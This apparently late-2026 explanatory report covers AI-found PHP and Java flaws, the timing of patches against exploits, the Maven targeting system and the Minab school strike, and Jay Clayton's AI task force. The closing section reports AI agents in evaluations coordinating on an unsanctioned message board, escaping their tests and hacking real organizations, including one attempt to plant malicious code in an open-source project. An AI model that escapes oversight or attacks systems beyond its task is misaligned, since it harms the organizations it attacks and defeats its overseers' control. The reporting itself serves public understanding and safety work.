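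By October 26, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful takeovers of honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attackers. He had deliberately configured them in a way that made the attack easier. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful break-in at a real organization by that date. Palo Alto Networks had linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency but withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the intruder got in. Some victims may not have noticed or reported a break-in. Trail of Bits also said it had an unreleased exploit that worked on ordinary server setups, so the lack of mass break-ins in October did not mean the danger had passed.

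The patches also left another serious PHP flaw unfixed. Someone publicly disclosed it two days after their release, and PHP's developers did not announce the updates expected to fix it until about four weeks later, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. On November 19 the developers patched seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October repair was incomplete, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

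### The Java flaw

Calif announced another flaw found with the help of AI on November 17, this time in Java, a programming language used in banking, aviation and telecommunications. A researcher found the flaw in an hour and had a first working exploit two hours later, and the AI use cost less than $200 in total, according to *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026).

The flaw was in code that decodes Base64, a common way of writing data as plain text. If the decoder received 64 letter A's followed by an equals sign, it wrote 64 bytes into a space that might hold only 50, overwriting whatever lay next to it. This usually crashed the program, but an attacker who carefully arranged the neighboring data could take control of the server, as Calif demonstrated on Keycloak, a widely used login system. Otto (2026) explained in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that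 the faulty code runs only on certain processors and that each product needs a different exploit.

This time a patch was ready on the day of the announcement, and CISA issued an alert that evening. Two days later, security companies were seeing attempts to exploit the flaw but had confirmed no successful attack, according to *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026). The Java flaw was handled better than the PHP flaw, but owners still had to find all their copies of Java, including those inside other companies' products.

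### Patching time and exploit time

A system is exposed from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day its owner installs the patch. If both sides start when the flaw becomes public, exposure is the time taken to patch minus the time taken to write an exploit. If patching takes 30 days and writing an exploit takes 20, the system is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts exploit writing to one day, exposure rises to 29 days, and halving the patching time to 15 days still leaves 14 days of exposure.

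These figures describe the last owner to patch. To estimate the average exposure per system, suppose owners install the patch at a steady rate over *P* days and the exploit arrives on day *E*. The share still unpatched on that day is (*P* − *E*)/*P*, and those owners take another (*P* − *E*)/2 days on average to install it. Multiplying the two gives an average exposure of (*P* − *E*)²/(2*P*) days.

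| Days to patch | Days to exploit | Longest exposure | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 days | 1.7 days |
| 30 | 1 | 29 days | 14.0 days |
| 15 | 1 | 14 days | 6.5 days |

The average exposure rises more than eightfold in the second case, because two-thirds of owners used to finish patching before the first attack and now almost none do. Halving the patching time still leaves the average at nearly four times its original level. Owners would have to finish within 11 days to bring the longest exposure back to 10 days.

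Attackers can realistically build an exploit within a day. One security startup built an exploit for PHP2Shell in less than a day, and the first Java exploit took two hours, though neither was a tool that worked everywhere. Attackers who need only a day can save at most that day by working faster, unless they start before the flaw is public, as they did with PHP. Defenders could save much more time, but system owners have reasons to upgrade slowly. Clayton said in November that some systems were "not coming back as expected" after upgrades (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

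Owners can shorten their exposure without a patch by using a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the flawed software. CrowdSec, which sells such filters, had one running against PHP2Shell almost four hours before the fix came out. However, a filter stops only attacks it can recognize, so it is a temporary measure until the software is repaired.

### Whether attack or defense gains more

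Software makers have a head start because they can scan their code before they release it, while attackers have to wait for the product and often lack the source code. A complete repair also permanently removes a flaw for every customer who installs it. A company could scan each new version with AI and stop many flaws from reaching the public. On this view, AI will gradually help remove the flaws that are easy to find, and attackers will have to work harder to find the rest.

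Attackers need only one unpatched system. If each of a company's 100 computers has a 99 percent chance of being up to date, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is not. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what changed. AI makes that comparison faster, which increases the risk to owners who have not installed the patch.

The first argument holds only when somebody maintains the software and its owners install the updates. The second is weaker than it sounds, because an unpatched computer may be unreachable from outside or hold nothing of value, and a well-divided network can stop an intruder who takes over that computer from reaching others. Both arguments can be right about different organizations. A large company that patches within days may become safer because of AI, while a town council running an abandoned version of PHP becomes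 easier to attack. The PHP figures suggest that many organizations are in the council's position.

Joseph Alm, a Department of Homeland Security official, predicted in August that "there will be a multiyear phase where everyone is vulnerable", followed by "something that looks more normal". This would make sense if defenders need a few years to work through a large stock of old flaws. The length of that phase depends mostly on how quickly owners patch or retire old systems, and on whether new software, much of which AI now writes, contains fewer flaws than the software it replaces.

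## AI in war, counterterrorism and trade during 2026

Outside cybersecurity, the strongest evidence for Clayton's claim comes from the war the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the AI-enabled Maven Smart System. They hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, where at least 157 people died. Defense One reported that the intelligence agencies' March threat assessment described the use of AI in targeting as a significant shift in modern warfare.

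### How Maven proposes a target

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. The software company Palantir has since turned it into a system for planning attacks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.

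If a radar switches on at a site that a satellite photographed the day before, Maven can place the signal and the photograph at the same point on a map, so nobody has to match them across two programs. It can then propose the site as a target, rank it against others, pick the unit best placed to strike it, and suggest a route and a weapon. An officer approves or rejects the plan. After the strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems to do this work.

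Maven has included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024, but accounts of what Claude does there differ. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scans and summarizes documents. Air Force Times reported that it also ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cited a source close to Anthropic who said that Claude did not draw up target lists. The government apparently also used Elon Musk's AI to enable strikes. Akram-Boshar (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* that the government had acknowledged this in a lawsuit over one of Musk's data centers.

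### Speed and results in the Iran war

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defense targets. That is about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's pace.

The first day's total is a poor measure of what AI contributed. Albergotti explained that the military chooses fixed sites such as bases in advance, from lists it has compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets. US forces therefore probably did not need AI to find most of the first 1,000 targets, but it could still have helped them match weapons to those targets and plan so many strikes at once.

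Comparing the same task before and after AI is a better measure of its effect on speed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That is at least 400 times faster. A warning that arrives half an hour late may be useless to a pilot. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose US Central Command ran the campaign, also said that AI had reduced jobs of hours or days to seconds. Both men were praising their own forces' tools, but even if they exaggerated tenfold, the gain in speed would be large.

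AI has changed how the US military fights, but the Iran war gives little reason to think that it has changed who wins. Faster strikes did not end the war quickly. Cooper said that the campaign achieved its military objectives in under 40 days. But O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

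Israel has also used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets for years. In a June speech, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that AI and other technologies were "rewriting the reality of conflict" and cited an estimate that a Russian recruit who reaches the front in Ukraine survives for 20 to 35 minutes (Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He attributed much of this to cheap, efficient drones. But drones steered by people can also kill, so the estimate is stronger evidence of the effect of drones than of AI.

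### The Minab school strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. On the morning of February 28, the school announced it was closing because of the war. Many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children before at least two missiles hit. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. An Iranian prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead students, though many reports called the school a girls' school.

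President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame. The New York Times (2026) reported that by March 11 a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. The newspaper's sources thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake.

Albergotti's sources also blamed people, saying that the site had probably been on an old target list and that reviewers had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. The school even appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

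One analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because it was in a system not connected to the targeting database, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report.

In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased review of a strike on an Iranian school. The summary of Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) also lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts among the causes. Bloomberg also found that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

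These accounts are compatible. If people had failed to update a database that listed the school as part of a base, Maven could have recommended the school as a target while working as designed, and a person could then have approved it without checking. The military has made similar mistakes before. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compared Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021.

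AI can still make such mistakes more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose, for example, that preparing a strike takes ten hours and checking that the target is military takes another 30 minutes. Skipping the check would save only about 5 percent of the total time. If AI cuts the preparation to five minutes, the same check takes up about 86 percent of the time, and a commander in a hurry has a strong reason to shorten it.

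The check is still possible. Half an hour on each of 1,000 targets is 500 hours of work, which 63 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. The US military has enough people for that, so if reviewers had too little time, the Pentagon had chosen to assign too few of them or to strike too quickly. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI could speed up that kind of error. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would put 13 mistakes on a list of 13,000 targets.

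#### The UN's findings and the official response

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion on September 17, saying it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and a sports facility, and that both strikes were war crimes (Le Poidevin (2026), in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. Anzalone took this to mean that the United States had targeted the school intentionally. However, the mission classed the crime as an indiscriminate attack, and its investigators said US forces had acted recklessly. Someone who aims at a building without checking its current use fits that description, so the UN's findings do not rule out old data as the explanation.

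The Pentagon has said little. Cooper promised that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the military was still investigating and that it never targets civilians, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the later delay came from having to examine failures that went back years. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)), but by November 26 the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

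Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. If Anthropic does not know, outsiders probably cannot determine Claude's role until the Pentagon publishes its review.

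### Counterterrorism

Counterterrorism agencies collect far more material than their staff can review. Suppose a raid yields 2,000 hours of recordings in a language for which an agency has five translators. If each translator can get through four hours a day, the job would take 100 days. Software that makes rough translations and searches them for names and places could pick out the 20 most promising hours, which the translators could finish on the first day. But if the software misinterpreted a code word, the translators might not reach the most important recording until near the end.

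Project Maven's original task, searching drone footage, was an early use of AI for this kind of sorting. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied Maven's early use in US strikes in Somalia, where US forces fight the militant group al-Shabaab. Civilian harm increased after the military introduced AI, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. AI may not have caused the increase, because Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, a month before Project Maven began. But the increase is evidence against the idea that better image analysis automatically makes strikes more precise.

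Terrorist groups have used AI mostly for propaganda. In 2024, William Burns, then the CIA's director, told senators that militants in the Arabian Peninsula had made videos with AI to inspire attacks by people acting alone. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in its 2025 terrorism assessment that extremists were using AI to produce propaganda.

A few attackers have used AI more directly. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and the FBI later said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. People could find such information long before chatbots existed, so he may not have needed AI to carry out the attack.

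None of these cases shows AI helping analysts uncover a plot they would otherwise have missed. In his June speech, Ratcliffe described the CIA's widespread adoption of AI but gave no example from counterterrorism. Agencies usually keep such successes secret to protect their methods, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence against Clayton's claim about counterterrorism. The claim may be true, but Clayton gave the public no way to check it.

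### Trade and economic security

At his Senate confirmation hearing on July 15, Clayton explained why he linked trade with security. "National security and economic security are synonymous," he said, according to *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. He argued that adversaries look for economic as well as military ways to harm Americans, and that the country depends on its financial infrastructure. He therefore wanted intelligence assessments to cover the economic effects of events more fully. He called AI "a game changer" that was both an opportunity and a threat.

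The practical part of this argument is sensible. An attack that stopped banks from making payments would be a national emergency even if nobody fired a shot, and intelligence agencies should be able to warn of it. But economic and national security are not the same, because governments sometimes have to weigh one against the other. When a government forbids a company to sell chips to a rival country, for example, it gives up revenue to gain safety.

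#### US controls on AI chips

At the hearing, Clayton cited chip controls as an example of how commercial and security interests overlap, and he recalled attempts to divert restricted chips to China. Companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run AI models, so limiting the supply can slow a rival's progress. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export the most advanced AI chips to China.

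The government later relaxed this policy. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department said it would consider license applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The government was now willing to lift part of a security restriction in return for money, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that security and commerce are the same.

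Some restrictions evidently remained in November 2026, when a senator accused the commerce secretary of ignoring warnings about smuggling. Because of smuggling, the restrictions may also be weaker in practice than on paper.

#### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could let a Brazilian bank use a restricted model over the internet, but installing the model on the bank's own servers in Brazil would fall under the controls. The exemption lets Chinese companies keep foreign customers while the models stay in China.

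The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or published papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. These exceptions matter because Chinese companies have openly released many of their strongest models. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

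The United States has mainly tried to keep AI hardware from China, and China now proposes to control exports of AI know-how. These policies are good evidence that AI has changed trade rules, though they do not show how much trade has been lost or redirected. China's controls may have little effect if officials approve most applications. Companies can also adjust to both sets of rules by moving their computing or changing what they sell.

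#### Business

Anthropic lost much of its military business in a dispute over how the US military could use its models. The company refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role, according to Klare. However, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April. The theft of AI secrets is another reason for companies to treat security as a commercial matter.

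## July to October 2026: Clayton takes charge of intelligence and AI policy

Clayton had spent most of his career in corporate law and finance before he took charge of the intelligence agencies on August 3, 2026. He has degrees in engineering, economics and law, and helped lead the cybersecurity group at the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. From May 2017 to December 2020, he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. According to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), a press release from his new office, the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions in those years, which led to over $10 billion in penalties and repaid gains. He later chaired the investment company Apollo Global Management. In 2025 he became US attorney for the Southern District of New York, one of the country's most prominent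 federal prosecutors.

The SEC makes companies tell investors about their risks and punishes those that mislead them, but it doesn't decide which companies are good investments. Clayton took a similar approach to AI companies in October, relying on prompt reporting and existing law.

### What Clayton told the Senate

By law, a DNI must have "extensive national security expertise". In a questionnaire for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Clayton acknowledged that he had "not directly managed intelligence activities". He argued that national security includes economic security, financial integrity and the protection of critical infrastructure, and that he had worked on all three. He also cited his office's terrorism and espionage cases and his work at the SEC on the risks of investing in Chinese companies.

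Almost any senior financial regulator would qualify under a definition this broad. Clayton's work as a prosecutor is better evidence, because terrorism and espionage are national security matters in the ordinary sense. But the broad definition helps explain why he mentioned trade and business alongside warfare in November.

Clayton said little about AI or cyber operations at his Senate hearing on July 15. He mentioned neither in his opening remarks, *Statement of Jay Clayton* (2026). He later said that the country's adversaries should not benefit from American AI.

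After the hearing, Senator Michael Bennet asked Clayton in writing whether he would help pass a bill to give Congress timely intelligence on how adversaries use advanced AI models. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton*, Clayton promised to work with the committee to ensure that adversaries "cannot use advanced AI models" to undermine national security, but he did not promise to support the bill. Intelligence agencies can't fully achieve that goal, because they can warn of misuse but can't stop a foreign group from running a model that anyone can download.

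Bennet also asked about the Strategic Futures Group, a team that had studied long-term trends in technology and economics until Gabbard abolished it. Clayton would not commit to bringing it back, saying he did not yet know the details of her changes. Tom Cotton, the committee's chairman, asked whether China and other adversaries were probably trying to discourage construction of AI data centers in the United States. Clayton said he knew of no intelligence on the subject but agreed to direct the agencies to monitor "agents of foreign propaganda".

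Bennet also asked Clayton to base his public statements about foreign threats to elections on credible intelligence. Clayton's reply was broad enough to cover his November claim about AI. He said his public statements "will always reflect current IC intelligence assessments" (IC means intelligence community). The November claim agreed with the agencies' March assessment and the Five Eyes warning in June, but the promise gives the public no way to tell how confident the agencies are in a particular statement or what evidence they have for it.

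### The creation of the task force

The Senate confirmed Clayton in late July, and within about two months he was also in charge of AI policy. On September 29, the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The accord is voluntary and leaves the companies to police the risks of AI themselves. President Trump has called their commitments "morally binding".

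On October 2, CBS News' *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say* reported that officials were discussing whether Clayton could lead AI policy while remaining DNI. Trump announced the appointment two days later. He told the task force to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune.

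Clayton was already using "superintelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. On October 3, Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quoted him as saying that the president wanted to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence".

Early reports differed on who led the task force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, wrote that Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would head it. Rozen (2026), in *Trump AI task force leaders to meet on Thursday, vice chair says*, identified Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, as vice chair. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, identified Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as vice chair. The simplest reading is that Clayton is the chair and has more than one deputy.

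| Leader | Regular post | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chairs the task force and helps lead work on the accord |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | FTC chairman | Law enforcement and responsibility |

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, shares the work on the accord with Clayton. The director is the White House official who coordinates US cybersecurity policy, a job Clayton took on in November.

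### The charter and the deadline

The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday, October 15, and adopted its charter. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. A White House account of the meeting also said the charter established the group for 120 days, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews, leader* (2026). The period ends on February 12, 2027, counting from the formal start on October 15 rather than from Trump's announcement on October 4.

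The task force was on day 38 of 120 when Clayton, discussing AI on ABC on November 22, spoke of "a step change in technology."

At the October meeting, the task force agreed to ask the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. It is to cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses
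- the control of models and accountability for what they do

Clayton said David Sacks, a technology investor, would lead the study. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sacks and Michael are wary of rules that might slow AI development. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council's job as advising the president and recommending ways to strengthen American leadership in science and technology. The council can still identify serious risks in its study, but Sacks's views and its mission give it reasons to avoid recommending anything that would slow American companies.

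### Existing law instead of new rules

Stan wrote that the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, citing Bloomberg's report of the White House account. Clayton said the government would act against wrongdoing by AI companies through the FTC or the Justice Department.

Kupor gave the main argument against new regulation in his interview with Curi. He said it would be a mistake to "assume a static set of knowledge", because rules based on that assumption could have unintended consequences. Events in 2026 partly support his argument. Mythos Preview was so much better at writing exploits than Anthropic's previous model that a rule based on the older model's abilities would have been out of date by April.

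But rules don't have to depend on what a particular model can do. A requirement to tell the government about a break-in within 24 hours would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's. Kupor's argument works against detailed technical standards, but it is much weaker against a requirement like this. Most US voters wanted new rules, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Rozen cited in early October.

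Kupor and other officials think that audits by outside firms and direct reports to company boards could achieve much of what regulation would, because securities law could then apply. For example, if an auditor tells an AI company's board that its model can be made to attack hospital networks, and the company then tells investors that the model has no serious security problems, the company could face a fraud case even though no law sets a safety standard for AI models.

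This approach suits Clayton's experience at the SEC, but it protects investors more directly than it protects the public. If the same company told its investors the truth and released the model anyway, it might not break any securities law, but the hospitals would be no safer.

#### The demand to report incidents

In the week of the task force's first meeting, its four leaders warned AI companies in a joint message that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. It is unclear whether the full task force discussed the warning on October 15. The group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to Stan.

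Michael's role on the task force is to work out how companies should give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

These categories differ greatly in frequency and seriousness. A break-in at an AI company may be rare and urgent, while users of a popular chatbot may attempt thousands of jailbreaks a day. If companies had to report every attempt, officials could spend much of their time ruling out reports that did not matter, as PHP's security team did. If companies reported only the cases they considered serious, they could leave out the most embarrassing ones. The task force also needs to decide whether the reporting deadline runs from the incident or from its discovery. If a test model enters data on a government website on Monday and its developer notices on Thursday, a 24-hour limit could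 expire on Tuesday or on Friday.

Since the accord is voluntary, the government would have to use another law to punish a company that reports late. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a company that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one. A case against a company that had promised nothing would be harder to bring.

### Clayton's October warnings

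On CNBC the next morning, Clayton discussed the task force's first meeting. He also said AI magnifies existing cybersecurity risks in the digital infrastructure behind public goods, national defense and global communications, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

This statement was more modest than the one he made in November. "Magnifies existing risks" suggests more attacks of the same kinds, or worse effects from them, while "a step change in technology" suggests a break with the past. Both can be true, since a new technology can make old attacks much more common. The evidence available in October fit the earlier wording well. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used AI with familiar hacking tools, and the PHP flaws were dangerous partly because so many websites ran old software.

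On CNBC, Clayton also called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" and urged companies and government agencies to be vigilant. The interview covered the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and former OpenAI employee. Prosecutors allege that he put a recording device in a conference room used by an OpenAI executive. Clayton said the case pointed to efforts to keep pace with or overtake the United States in AI.

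The prosecutors' narrower case concerned the alleged interception of spoken conversations, and as of October 17 they had not charged Alfozan with espionage. The allegation does not establish that he was working for a government or a rival company. Clayton may have known more than the public did, but he was describing the motive for an act that no court had yet found to have occurred.

If the allegation is true, it would show that people want to steal AI companies' secrets, which supports Clayton's point about business more than his point about cyberattacks. It would be weak evidence about AI in cyber operations, because spies were hiding microphones in meeting rooms long before AI existed.

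### The CIA's version of the claim

On September 8, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said much of what Clayton would say in November. He told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that the big change of the past two years was "the speed and scale that AI brings to cyber operations". According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, he said attacks that recently took hundreds of hours of manual labor now take hours or even minutes. He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the main state threats.

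Unlike Clayton, the CIA's deputy director gave a rough measure of the change, from "hundreds of hours" to "hours". If those mean 200 hours and two hours of human work, AI now does 99 percent of the job, and the same staff could attack up to 100 times as many targets. Anthropic's estimate for the espionage campaign implies only five to ten times as many.

However, the first figure is hours of labor, while the second seems to be the time an attack takes from start to finish. Ten people can share 200 hours of work and finish in 20 hours. If AI finishes the same attack in two hours, it is ten times faster, not 100 times. A tenfold gain would still be large, and it fits the recorded cases better.

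Clayton listed complexity along with the CIA official's "speed and scale", as the Five Eyes agencies had listed sophistication in June. Both men also said that AI helps defenders. The similar wording makes it likely that Clayton was repeating a view already common in the intelligence agencies. But their agreement does not independently confirm that view, because officials who read the same secret reports tend to reach the same conclusions.

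In the PHP emergency, defenders had some of the best models available and still could not make millions of owners install a patch. This suggests that the CIA official was wrong to think the side with "the superior technology" would win the contest between attackers and defenders.

### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

In some ways, Clayton's job as DNI helps him set AI policy. A DNI sees secret reports on what foreign governments are doing with AI, and may learn of an attack months before the public does. Without that information, a policymaker could spend too much effort on imagined dangers and miss real ones. The task force's risk study covers three subjects, and intelligence agencies may know things about two of them, cybersecurity and biosecurity, that scientists and companies do not.

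Curi reported another argument for choosing Clayton, that he was expected to bring cohesion to the task force as he does to the intelligence agencies. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had encouraged some government oversight of AI, including voluntary reviews of new models by the Commerce Department, while Sacks and Michael worried about holding companies back. A DNI is used to reconciling such differences, because the job involves coordinating 18 agencies that mostly belong to other departments.

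The comparison has limits. Clayton had been DNI for only two months when Trump chose him, so he had little record of bringing the agencies together. A DNI's legal powers also cover intelligence work and give him no command over the FTC or the Commerce Department's model reviews, so his influence on AI policy comes from the president's support. Even within intelligence, Clayton told the Senate committee that he would share responsibility for the NSA and other defense agencies with the Pentagon.

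After two weeks, people in Washington seemed to like Clayton's work. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported on October 19 that he had received "mostly positive marks" and quoted a description of him as "hyper-competent". Their approval doesn't settle whether future intelligence chiefs should have the same job.

The appointment also took Clayton well outside a DNI's usual work. He would now lead "broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions", DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Intelligence agencies mainly study foreign threats, but AI policy also affects American workers, schools and businesses. The division of work reduces this mismatch somewhat, because Ferguson and Kupor come from civilian agencies and the task force is to send its findings on jobs and the economy to the Labor Department.

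Secrecy is harder to deal with. Companies and the public can usually read and dispute the Commerce Department's reasons for a proposed rule, but they cannot do the same when Clayton says that secret intelligence supports a policy. Much of the evidence about AI is also held privately, so outsiders may be able to correct mistakes that the agencies cannot see. The task force could publish as much of its evidence as possible and say how confident the agencies are in the rest.

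Reporting jailbreaks also raises privacy concerns, because a company may have to include a customer's conversation with its model, and the customer may be an American who was only experimenting. Senator Ron Wyden had asked Clayton whether a Supreme Court ruling in June on cellphone location data limited the agencies' access to commercially available information about Americans. Clayton answered that he would have to review how they collect it. The task force will face a similar issue when it decides which agencies may read and keep the companies' reports.

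Clayton's two jobs can also conflict. As DNI, he promised to provide intelligence that is "objective, and independent of political considerations". As head of the task force, he answers to a president who wants no bottlenecks on innovation. Suppose the agencies concluded that an American company's new model was helping foreign hackers and that only delaying its release would stop them. Clayton would have to present the president with a conclusion that called the policy he leads into question, and he would have more reason to soften it than a DNI with no part in AI policy.

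## July to early December 2026: AI-enabled attacks rise

In July 2026, a few weeks before Clayton took office, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being told to. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' cybersecurity skills and had supposedly isolated them from one another. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

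Anthropic had similar trouble. Models from both companies escaped their tests, reached the internet and hacked various organizations, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then found that agents in one of its routine tests had acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

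An attack normally starts with a person who wants something from the victim. These agents attacked while working on other tasks, so a company can now cause a break-in by testing a model carelessly. Such cases are still few and happened under looser conditions than most users get. The rise in attacks that autumn came mainly from people who deliberately used AI tools to attack.

### Japan's breach reports

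The most useful figures on that rise come from Japan, where companies must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. The commission released preliminary statistics for the first time in October, according to the Nippon.com article *Double Trouble* (2026). The reports and breach sizes below come from the commission's one-page summary of recent leaks through unauthorized access, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

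| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of more than 1 million people affected |
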